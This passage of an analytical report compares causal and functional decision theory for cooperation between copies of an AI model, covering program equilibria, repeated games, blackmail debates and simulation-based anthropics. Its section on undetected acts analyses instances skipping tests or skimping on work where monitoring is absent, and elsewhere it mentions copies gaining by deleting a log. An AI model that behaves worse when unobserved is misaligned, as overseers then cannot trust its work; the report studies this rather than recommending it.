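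A sturdier program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to need proof that the other will cooperate first. When Critch put the puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none initially gave the correct answer with a valid argument. The result follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. Their code guarantees that this is true if they can prove it, because each cooperates on finding such a proof. By Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, the proof exists and is short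 enough for both to find.

Other programs achieve cooperation by simulating their opponents. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes one that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Because each program has some chance of cooperating without simulating, a chain of simulations eventually ends.

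Full access to another system's code is rare, however, and a neural network can hardly take another network of its own size as input. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) therefore let each policy observe only a single number, a noisy measure of how much it differs from the other policy. Two *principals*, the parties the agents act for, each submit a policy, which receives this number and then chooses a move.

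In one of their examples, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 3. Each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both principals submit a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate.

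Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 to gain an edge. The gap is now 0.1, so its own policy cooperates 80 percent of the time and the other policy 90 percent. The principal saves 0.2 in costs but loses 0.3 in benefits. When its policy cooperates less, the other policy's cooperation falls by half as much, so *k* is 0.5. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if *b* is at least twice *c*. The running example, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, just meets this condition.

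More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome in which each player does at least as well as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. Full access to the code allows the same cooperative outcomes. Each principal reasons in the ordinary way, by considering what would happen if it alone changed its policy. In Kundu and colleagues' similarity equilibrium, by contrast, an agent considering a change expects similar agents to make it too.

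The measure has to reflect how the policies will act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive only partial information about each other, and mentions agents who know little more than that they share a base model. The paper proves that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes, the stable outcomes are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Two operators who use the same model with private prompts are in this position, because either can add an instruction to defect and the other will still see the same weights. Testing has a similar weakness, since a program can behave differently on any input the tests leave out.

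### Choosing a policy and running one

In these games the opponent reads the principal's program, so the principal's choice of program causes the opponent's move. A CDT principal can therefore choose FairBot for purely causal reasons, and so can an instance that writes its own binding policy before others inspect it.

An instance that is already running may have no way to affect what another copy does. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms that print their answers at the same moment. Each has read the other's code, but neither's printed answer can affect the other's. Judged only by its effects, printing "defect" would earn a FairBot a larger payoff. Critch rejects this reasoning because the programs' code makes it logically impossible for one to defect while the other cooperates. A strict causal theorist can agree that submitting FairBot was wise and still hold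 that printing "cooperate" is not the best act.

Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that analysing the choice of programs avoids the question of how the agent itself should reason. They suggest this may be appropriate because people do design the agents. Causal reasoning about policies may be enough for an operator deciding how to configure many instances, but it doesn't give a CDT instance a reason to carry out the policy once nobody can respond to what it does.

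### More than one stable outcome

Incentives can make cooperation stable without ensuring that it happens. If one copy always defects, the other loses *c* each time it cooperates and gains nothing in return, so its best reply is always to defect, however high *d* is. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. Tewolde and colleagues note that this holds under all four of their arrangements, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that it holds in open-source games however much the programs can see. A good contract can fail for the same reason, since a copy that expects the other to reject the contract loses nothing by rejecting it too.

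There are also lopsided equilibria. In one that Oesterheld and colleagues mention, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 70 percent of the time. With b = 2 and c = 1, the first earns 0.4 a round and the second 1.3. Both do better than under mutual defection, so neither wants to end cooperation. But if each player aims for the equilibrium that favours itself, they may fail to reach any equilibrium.

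The problem also appears in experiments with people. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By their seventh repeated game, people cooperated in the first round 49 percent of the time when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium and 14 percent when it was not. One experiment in the survey, by Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak, used payoffs equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1, with d = 0.75. An estimated 61 percent of players followed grim trigger or tit for tat, well above the one third needed for cooperation to earn more than defection, yet 30 percent always defected.

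Learning algorithms can get stuck in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, with the two networks taking turns to improve against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. Cooperating only with similar policies helps a network only if its opponent already does the same, and a randomly initialised opponent does not. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium.

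Those who think incentives are enough can reply that copies of one model are unusually well placed to settle on the better equilibrium. An operator can tell every instance to open with cooperation and to punish defection. This raises *p*, and each instance then has its own reason to comply. The same instruction would not make a CDT agent cooperate in a single round without contact, where defecting is better for it whatever the others do. A long horizon also helps. When d is above 2/3, an even chance that the copy plays grim trigger is more than enough. Lopsided outcomes are also less of a threat between similar policies. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in symmetric games such as the donation game, under certain conditions on the measure of difference, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players gives them equal payoffs.

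Shared weights can also keep copies in the worse equilibrium. If earlier sessions of a model have always defected, a CDT instance has strong evidence that the next copy will too, so it defects. At d = 0.9, two such instances earn 0 each instead of 10, though neither is making a mistake by the standards of CDT. Two FDT agents that know they run the same computation cooperate, because each compares only the outcomes in which both adopt the same policy, and 10 is better than 0.

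## The view that a disagreement always remains

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) can accept everything that incentives achieve and still expect FDT to disagree with causal decision theory (CDT) in some cases. Contact between copies gives a CDT agent a reason to cooperate, but sometimes that reason disappears even though the copies still share a computation.

Here are four such cases, all with b = 2 and c = 1. The copies are exact, and each cares only about its own score.

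| Situation | Each CDT copy earns | Each FDT copy earns |
|---|---|---|
| One copy moves, the other sees the move and replies, and the game ends | 0 | 1 |
| Ten rounds, and both copies know which is the last | 0 | 10 |
| One joint task in which neither copy can ever detect a defection | 0 | 1 |
| An open-ended game with continuation probability d = 0.4 | 0 | 1.67 |

### Moves in turn

Suppose the first instance cooperates or defects, the second sees what it did and replies, and both sessions then end. If the first instance cooperated, the second already has its 2, and it keeps all of that by defecting but only 1 by cooperating. A CDT agent moving second therefore defects, whether the first instance cooperated or defected.

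A CDT agent moving first can predict that the second instance will defect either way by asking what it would do in that position. It expects -1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it defects. The causal response *k* is 0 even though the second instance sees the first one's move.

An FDT agent moving second chooses what its decision function outputs when the first instance has cooperated. The first instance predicts that output before it moves, so it cooperates if the output is "cooperate", and both earn 1. If the output is "defect", it defects and both earn 0. The FDT agent therefore cooperates after cooperation. It does not cooperate after a defection, because a first instance that predicted this would defect and leave it with -1.

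If the second mover is an FDT agent, *k* is 1. Even a CDT agent moving first would then cooperate, provided it knew that the second mover used FDT. So the theories disagree only about the second move. The first mover doesn't need to share the second mover's theory or weights if it can predict the reply, though shared weights make the prediction much easier.

The game has the same structure as a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A CDT agent knows it will have nothing to gain by paying once it reaches the city, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it behind. An FDT agent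 would pay. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and non-payers, agents who would pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for those who would not.

The forecast can be much less accurate in the game between copies. Let *f* be the probability that the first instance correctly forecasts how the second would answer cooperation. A second instance that returns favours earns *f*(*b* - *c*) on average, while one that exploits them earns (1 - *f*)*b*. Returning them is better when

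$$f > \frac{b}{2b-c}$$

The threshold is 2/3 in the running example and about 0.53 when b = 10 and c = 1.

### Setting aside what the agent has seen

When a CDT agent observes something, it rules out every possibility that conflicts with the observation. An FDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, uses the observation to identify which input it is setting the output for. It can still consider that it might have seen something else if its output had been different.

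Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it sees the million. It calculates that this policy is worth about $990,000 and that taking both boxes is worth about $11,000.

The second instance cooperates only because of this feature. An agent that treats itself as setting its function's output, but also takes the observed move as settled, would defect because defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. Two such agents would cooperate and earn 1 each if they moved simultaneously, but would earn 0 each if one could see the other's move first. The same is true of two copies that follow evidential decision theory. Either pair would gain by deleting the log before the second instance could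 read it.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an aversion to information as a defect in a decision theory, since economists usually hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. That principle is less reliable when several agents are involved. Here the second instance does worse because the first knows that the second will see its move, and chooses accordingly. Such effects are common in game theory, so they are weak evidence against a theory of choice.

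The other three cases do not depend on this feature. In each, a copy chooses before seeing what the other does in that round, so an agent could rule out whatever conflicts with its observations and still disagree with CDT.

### A known last round

Suppose the copies play ten rounds, see all past moves and know that the tenth round is the last. Game theorists solve such games by *backward induction*, starting from the last round. Cooperating in round ten can't be rewarded later, so two CDT copies both defect there. In round nine they know they will both defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they defect again. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so each copy earns 0.

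This argument requires common belief in rationality, meaning that each copy maximises its own causal expected payoff, believes that the other does so, believes that the other believes this, and so on. If one copy unexpectedly cooperates in round one, the other must keep this belief, treat the cooperation as a slip, and still expect defection from then on.

Two FDT copies reach round ten with the same record of past moves and the same prompt. One function determines both choices, so each copy compares the payoff of 1 if both cooperate with the payoff of 0 if both defect, and cooperates. The backward induction therefore never starts, and each copy earns 10 over the whole game.

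A long game also lets an FDT agent cooperate when it is far from sure that its partner is running the same computation. Suppose the probability of a match, *s*, is 0.2, and a partner running any other computation always defects. In a single round, the agent would cooperate only if *s* exceeded 0.5. Over ten rounds, cooperating until the partner defects gains 10 with probability 0.2 and loses 1 with probability 0.8, an average of 1.2, while defecting throughout yields 0. Cooperating is now better whenever *s* exceeds 1/11. If the partner has cooperated for nine rounds, the agent can be confident of a match by the last round, because any other partner would have defected.

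CDT agents can also escape the induction if they have some doubt about each other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson assumed a small chance that one player mechanically followed tit for tat. They proved that this puts an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on the size of that chance but not on the length of the game, so in a long game the players cooperate until near the end.

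A ten-round example with grim trigger in place of tit for tat shows why. Suppose each CDT copy thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the other plays grim trigger whatever happens. If all ordinary CDT agents defected from the start, one of them would do better by cooperating in round one. It would lose 1 with probability 0.85. With probability 0.15 it would find a reciprocating partner, and could then earn 1 in each of the first nine rounds and 2 by defecting in the last, for a total of 11. Its expected payoff is 0.8, compared with 0.3 for defecting at once.

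An ordinary agent also benefits if its partner believes it is a reciprocator, and a single defection would show that it isn't. In one equilibrium of this game, both copies are certain to cooperate in the first five rounds. Ordinary agents then randomise in rounds six to nine and defect in round ten. Each expects a payoff of 6.2 instead of 0. With a hundred rounds, both copies would be certain to cooperate in the first 95. If the chance of a reciprocator were half as large, cooperation would be uncertain in the last seven rounds instead of the last five.

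This helps strangers more than exact copies. A CDT instance that knows how it chooses, and knows that its partner has the same weights and prompt, can't think there is a 15 percent chance that the partner is a different kind of agent. The similarity that lets FDT copies cooperate therefore removes the doubt that would have let CDT copies cooperate. If the prompts differ, or an instance is unsure how its own model behaves, some doubt returns and most of the difference between CDT and FDT behavior disappears. But an ordinary CDT agent still defects in the final round, while an FDT agent cooperates if its partner is similar enough.

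### Acts that nobody will detect

Suppose two instances each write half of a program, and each chooses whether to test its own half. Testing lowers the payoff of the instance that does it by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the program later fails, nobody can tell which half was at fault or whether either instance skipped its tests.

When the probability of detection is zero, neither a fine nor the prospect of working together again can deter a CDT agent, so it skips the tests however long the partnership is likely to last. An FDT agent expects its copy, which has a matching prompt and faces the same temptation, to reach the same conclusion. Either both will test and earn 1 or both will skip and earn 0, so the FDT agent tests.

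Better monitoring can therefore lead agents following the two theories to act the same way on most of a project, but not all of it. If an operator checks nine of ten files, both agents may work carefully on those nine but behave differently on the tenth.

FDT does not require honesty for its own sake. Suppose only one instance has a chance to skimp on its work, while an operator closely checks the other's. If the second instance cannot foresee what the first will do, its behaviour does not depend on the first instance's decision function. An FDT agent in the first role then skimps, as a CDT agent would.

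Correlation alone isn't enough either. Soares and Levinstein imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, because its decision has no bearing on the prediction. Similarly, if an instance cooperates only because a label names its partner's model, the partner has no reason under FDT to cooperate in return, because the label would be the same whatever the partner decided.

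### A future too short to matter

When *d* is below *c/b*, a CDT agent defects even if it is certain that its copy plays grim trigger. At d = 0.4, for example, cooperating throughout is worth 1.67 and defecting immediately is worth 2. An FDT agent that is sure of a match still cooperates.

The future is too short for the CDT agent to cooperate, but it still lowers the value of *s* above which an FDT agent cooperates. Suppose the partner does whatever the agent does if both are running the same computation, and otherwise plays grim trigger. Cooperating then yields 1.67 with or without a match. Defecting yields 2 without a match and 0 with one, for an average of 2(1 - *s*). The FDT agent therefore cooperates if *s* is above 1/6, compared with 1/2 if there were no future. If a partner without a match would always defect, the threshold at d = 0.4 is 0.375.

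The extreme case is an instance that ends after a single task, so its *d* is 0. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example about one person that also fits a chain of such instances. An agent values getting fit, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, at $1,000,000 and skipping any one visit at $1,000. They argue that a CDT agent will always skip, because today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones. An FDT agent sees that next week's decision will be the same as today's, so it goes to the gym.

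The conclusion about CDT is too strong. A visit today may build a habit, and a session that does its share of a long job may leave notes that make the next session more likely to continue. A CDT agent can take both effects into account. The disagreement is over cases where a session leaves nothing that could influence later ones.

### Paying when the benefit is already secured

Critics of FDT object most strongly to the first of the four cases, in which an agent gives something up after it has received the benefit. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes the objection with a case of blackmail. The victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and is certain never to be in a similar situation again. The blackmailer predicts who will pay extremely reliably, though not infallibly. An FDT agent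 may refuse to pay because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," and that the victim should obviously pay.

The second instance in the sequential game is in a similar position, except that it has a gain instead of a loss. It already has 2, giving up 1 will not change the first instance's move, and nobody will reward or punish it afterwards. On Schwarz's view, the first instance's forecast explains why the second has the 2 but gives it no reason to return half.

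Schwarz also thinks that an agent should defect against its twin when the two move simultaneously, but there he can't appeal to a benefit that the agent has already seen. The same is true of the last of ten rounds, the undetected act and the short future. In these cases a causal theorist has to rely instead on Lewis's argument for defecting against a twin.

Whether an FDT agent pays a blackmailer depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly targets people who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a demand for $1,000 backed by a threat of $1,000,000 in damage. An agent known to pay always receives the demand and loses $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09 percent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after the letter arrives. At any error rate above 0.1 percent, it pays. In a 2022 comment on Schwarz's post, a reader pointed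 out this kind of threshold. Schwarz accepted it but replied that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for an FDT agent to refuse to pay even $1.

The main reply to Schwarz is that a theory should be judged by how well its followers do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT agents would pay to be bound in advance to act as FDT agents do, and ask why an agent should need the binding when it could just act that way. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent's earlier and later selves may disagree like this. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* asks which decision theory you would want to run, knowing that you might meet the blackmailer. For copies of a model, this is a practical choice. An operator who installs FDT in both instances of the sequential game gets 1 from each, and one who installs CDT gets 0.

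Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours, but he prefers to compare the theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. By that test, CDT does better in the second position, because after a cooperative first move a CDT agent gets 2 and an FDT agent gets 1. Defenders of FDT reply that a CDT agent will hardly ever see such a move, because a first mover who can predict it will defect. Both calculations are correct, but only the second includes the chance of reaching the situation.

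Schwarz also denies that FDT agents always do better even when that chance counts. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million in a box only for agents who would take both boxes in the original problem, so FDT agents find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such problems as unfair because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz asks for a standard of fairness that does not already favour FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal standard. The four games between copies do not need this exclusion, because their payoffs depend only on moves within the game.

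In another of Schwarz's cases, a person would be miserable as a parent but values existing. They have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist, so under FDT they should have a child and be miserable. One reader replied in 2022 that the comparison with CDT is unfair because a CDT agent's existence does not depend on its choice in this way. Another reader argued that the father cannot have faced quite the same choice. Schwarz answered that the person needs only reason to believe that he did, and asked for a proper application of FDT rather than informal remarks about linked decisions.

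More recent exchanges have clarified the disagreement but not resolved it. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* concedes that people who take one box do better on average, but holds that decision theory is about which act is rational, not what kind of agent to be. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, extends this to machines, arguing that the best disposition to program into an AI may resemble FDT without being a theory of rational choice. The post adds that each theory's followers do best if one counts only the kind of utility their theory treats as relevant.

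The central example for this view is Will MacAskill's Bomb. An agent sees a bomb in the left box and can pay $100 to take the right box instead. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. An FDT agent takes the left box even though it will burn to death, because agents who would take that box even after seeing a bomb in it almost always find it empty and save $100.

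*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that the agent does badly here but denies that this makes it irrational. It treats a predictor who responds to what an agent would do in some situation as another player in a game. The reply compares the bomber to a ransomware gang that attacks only companies it expects to pay. A policy of refusing can be worth having even if the gang occasionally misjudges a company and ruins it. The author writes, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and doubts that the word "rational" can settle which of them is right.

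The comparison fits copies better than it fits the bomb, because the first instance in the sequential game is another player with its own payoff, so there is no need to invent a motive for it. But standard game theory does not support FDT here. Its usual test for sequential games is *subgame perfection*, which requires each move to be the player's best option when the time comes to make it, and under that test both instances defect.

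Defenders have another argument that doesn't depend on judging whole policies. The pragmatic reply cites a 2021 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which a CDT agent knowingly accepts a bet that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. Since the buyer will leave at least one box, a CDT agent always thinks at least one of them is at least 50 percent likely to contain $3. It values that box at $1.50 or more, so it buys it. But the box it buys contains $3 only 25 percent of the time, so it loses 25 cents on average. A second instance of the buyer's model could play the seller. Schwarz's complaint about giving up a secured benefit does not answer this argument, because the buyer has received nothing in advance.

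*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and suggests a truce. It treats FDT as a theory of commitment, in which an agent resolves once to act from then on in whatever way it would have been good to have bound itself to act, and then keeps that resolution. Both sides already agree that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial. The essay describes a person who resolves by an act of will, and it leaves open whether anyone could keep the resolution when facing the bomb.

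An instance of a model has less opportunity to commit itself in advance. Its session may begin with the other copy's cooperative move already in the prompt, so the commitment would have to come from training or from the operator's instructions. A causal theorist can recommend installing the commitment because of how it affects first movers. The remaining dispute is whether an instance without it, having just received 2, has any reason to give up 1.

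## The view that causal theory already counts the copies

The debate so far has rested on the assumptions that an agent knows which instance it is and that its own act is the first thing it can affect. Some philosophers and game theorists drop one of these assumptions and find that causal decision theory (CDT) then supports more cooperation. An agent that might be a simulation of itself may be able to cause another agent to cooperate. An agent whose act comes from an earlier decision may be able to count that decision's other effects. In either case, the agent could cooperate without adopting functional decision theory (FDT).

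### Being unsure which instance one is

*Self-locating uncertainty* is uncertainty about one's own place in the world rather than about what the world is like. If two sessions receive the same prompt, the copy of the model in each may know everything about both sessions, including that there are only two, and still be unable to tell whether it is in the first or the second.

An example constructed for this report shows how such uncertainty can matter in CDT. Instance A plays the donation game with instance B. Before either moves, the operator runs a simulation of A on the prompt the real A will receive, and B then does whatever the simulation did. Both the simulation and the real A aim to maximise the real A's payoff. An instance reading this prompt can't tell whether it is the real A or the simulation, so it assigns probability one half to each.

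If the instance is the simulation, its cooperation causes B to cooperate, which brings the real A *b*. If it is the real A, cooperating costs *c* and has no effect on B. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}b - \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

A CDT agent cooperates whenever *b* is greater than *c*, which is true in every donation game. With b = 2 and c = 1, it expects to gain 0.5. An FDT agent also cooperates, but it expects to gain *b* - *c*, or 1, because it treats itself as choosing for the simulation and the real A together. The CDT agent has a one-half chance of determining B's move and only a one-half chance of paying the cost, so it needs a much smaller benefit than if it were certain to pay. If it were certain to pay, *k* would be 0.5 and the agent would be indifferent at these values.

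*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the same argument to Newcomb's problem. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the predictor's simulation or the real agent, taking one box is worth $499,500 more in expectation than taking both.

The odds are harder to settle if the operator runs the simulation only with probability *s* and B otherwise chooses for its own reasons. Philosophers disagree about such cases, as they do about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and erase her memory of any earlier waking. *Halfers* think she learns nothing about the coin from waking. By their reasoning, the simulation exists with probability *s*, and if it exists, the instance is equally likely to be the simulation or the real A, so the instance is the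 simulation with probability *s*/2. *Thirders* count the expected number of instances in each position. On average there are one real A and *s* simulations, so they put the probability at *s*/(1 + *s*).

| Agent | Cooperates when b = 2, c = 1 if s is above | Cooperates when b = 10, c = 1 if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CDT with thirding | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.67 | 0.18 |

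With thirding, a CDT agent uses the same condition as an FDT agent, *sb* > *c*. If *s* is 0.6 and *b* is 2, two CDT agents with the same goals and information can act differently because they count instances differently.

### Simulations inside simulations

In this example the operator forces B to follow the simulation. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study agents that decide for themselves how to respond to a simulation.

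The first example is a device that takes both agents' code, simulates one round of the prisoner's dilemma between them and shows the result to the real agents before they move. The simulated agents have no such device, so an agent that has watched a simulation knows it is real. Its move can no longer influence its opponent, so it defects whatever it has seen. Since the real agents will defect anyway, a simulated agent achieves nothing by cooperating. The only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection, as in a two-round prisoner's dilemma where only the second round counts.

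Kovarik and colleagues then give the simulated agents the same device, so they too watch a simulation before they move. The agents in that simulation watch another, and so on. The chain eventually ends because each request to the device has a small probability of failing, such as 1 percent. When a request fails, the agents who made it must move at once. The agents one level up see the result and then move, and this continues upwards until the real agents have seen all the results. Only the real agents' moves affect anyone's payoff. With a 1 percent failure rate, the device runs 99 simulations on average.

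An agent can now count the simulations below it but not the levels above it. The device grants a request with probability *d*, here 0.99. The probability that an agent is real is 1 - *d*, or 1 percent, however many simulations it has seen.

Suppose both agents play grim trigger and treat the simulations below them as past rounds. An agent that defects gains *c* if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and defect in turn, all the way up, and the real payoff falls from *b* - *c* to 0. Cooperating is at least as good when

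$$(1-d)\,c \;\le\; d\,(b-c), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

This is the threshold for the continuation probability in a repeated game. Kovarik and colleagues prove that, for any game and any number of players, every combination of strategies has the same expected payoffs under recursive joint simulation as in an infinitely repeated game whose payoffs are scaled by 1 - *d*.

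The proof has two steps. The first step takes a repeated game in which every round counts and replaces it with one in which only the last round counts, though nobody knows which round that is. Expected payoffs stay the same because each round's weight in the original game equals its chance of being the last round in the new one. The second step matches the rounds to the simulations. The deepest simulation starts last but finishes first, so it corresponds to round one, and the real game corresponds to the final round.

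The equivalence includes the problems of repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are unfair arrangements, such as one in which an agent must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to avoid the worst outcomes, since they would probably hand their choices to such a device only if everyone expected to gain. A fixed limit on the number of simulations can also lead to defection, as a known last round does in a repeated game. If the device never runs more than three simulations, an agent that has seen three knows it is real, and backward induction then leads to defection at every level.

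The result also holds for an agent working out its own position from inside the process. Thirders and most halfers about Sleeping Beauty agree on the probabilities here, even though many indistinguishable versions of the agent are waiting for results. They agree because the agent has seen a definite number of simulations by the time it has to move, and agents see exactly that number at only one level. The probability that it is *n* levels below reality is then *d*ⁿ(1 - *d*), which is also the chance that a repeated game continues for exactly *n* more rounds.

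Kovarik and colleagues contrast this mechanism with cooperation based on similarity. Their agents cooperate because an opponent may observe what they do, so a causal theorist can accept the whole argument, and the agents need not be copies. The mechanism is what this report calls a causal channel. It makes the two theories agree by adding contact between the agents, but the theories still disagree about agents without contact.

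The agents must be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues see no obstacle to this in principle, since an AI system receives its surroundings as a stream of bits that a simulator can reproduce. Simulating the surroundings is easy if, for example, two donors each give a trusted third party a program that reads the results of earlier simulations and outputs a sum between $0 and $100,000. But if the programs had to make the donations from the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

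### Beliefs that favour the best policy

Cooper and colleagues examine whether a CDT agent can use the same reasoning when nobody runs a simulation. Their standard is the policy that would be best in advance, taking into account everything correlated with having it, including how predictors and twins behave. They then look for beliefs about the agent's own location under which CDT endorses that policy.

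In their model, the agent's policy assigns a probability to each act, and a *dependence function* gives the probability of each act a twin or predictor might take in response. They develop four approaches that differ in what they require of this function.

| Approach | What the agent supposes | What the dependence function must be |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | The other party runs a fixed number of simulations of the agent and acts on the results | A polynomial with no negative coefficients |
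| Approximation | The other party runs more and more simulations, which match its real behaviour ever more closely | Continuous |
| Local simulation | The simulations match how the other party responds to small changes in the agent's policy | Differentiable |
| Generalised Generalised Thirding | The agent may be any part of the world that depends on its policy, with more weight on parts that respond more strongly | Differentiable |

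The last approach does not rely on simulations. Cooper and colleagues defend it by suggesting that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing functions. If a prediction is certain to match the agent's act, perhaps the agent should treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself.

Every approach except the approximation method makes the best policy *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it finds no act with better causal consequences. Under the approximation method, some sequence of ratifiable policies approaches the best one as the approximation improves. But policies other than the best one can also be ratifiable.

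In a variant of the donation game, B runs two independent simulations of A and cooperates only if both cooperate, with b = 2 and c = 1. If A cooperates with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 2*p*² - *p*, so always cooperating is best and earns 1. Yet a CDT agent that expects to defect will defect, because one simulation can't change B's move if the other is going to defect. Cooperating a quarter of the time is also ratifiable, because the two acts then have equal causal value and the agent has no reason to change, even though this is the worst policy, with an expected loss of 0.125.

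Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a more elaborate case. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora must choose twice after taking a drug that stops her forming memories. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of Dorothea, with Theodora following the majority five times out of six. Dorothea then assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation herself. CDT endorses the best policy, cooperating about 88 percent of the time, which has a payoff of 2.19. It also endorses always defecting, which has a payoff of 2.08, and the worst policy, cooperating about 36 percent of the time, which has a payoff of 1.68.

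This happens because a policy is ratifiable if no small shift towards any act raises the payoff expected in advance, to first order. Any local maximum passes this test, and a local minimum can pass too if the slope there is zero. An FDT agent compares whole policies, so it can identify the best one. The difference disappears in the plain donation game because B's chance of cooperating rises linearly with A's. Every small step towards cooperation therefore changes the expected payoff by the same amount, and only the best policy is ratifiable.

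Sudden jumps in the dependence function cause a deeper problem. For example, a partner might cooperate only with an agent that is certain to cooperate, and defect against one that cooperates 99.9 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that when such jumps are allowed, no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs always makes the best policy ratifiable. To count as reasonable, the beliefs must take seriously the chance of being any exact copy that might exist, and give no weight to being in a position that has no chance of arising.

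### The decision as a cause

In another causal argument, the agent is certain of who it is and its decision is part of the causal graph. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) develops this argument from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to.

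Spohn, who had argued for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since the 1970s, thinks this account confuses the decision with the act. A decision before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The effects of deciding to drink, taken together, are $10,000 and a few bad hours, so a causal theorist should make that decision and then carry it out. Spohn takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider.

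Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the agent's decision, or the beliefs and desires that produce it, also causes the prediction. Spohn contrasts this with Ellery Eells's analysis, in which an unknown common cause produces both the prediction and the decision. Once the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its act gives no further evidence about that cause, so the agent should take both boxes. Spohn accepts this reasoning for Eells's graph but thinks the decision itself can be the common cause of the act and the prediction, in which case the agent should take one box.

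This doesn't commit Spohn to treating every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, since abstaining won't remove the gene. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire and so wouldn't smoke. All the arrows in Spohn's graphs are ordinary causal ones. If someone redraws the graph without the decision, the arrow that seems to run backwards from the act to the prediction only stands for their shared cause.

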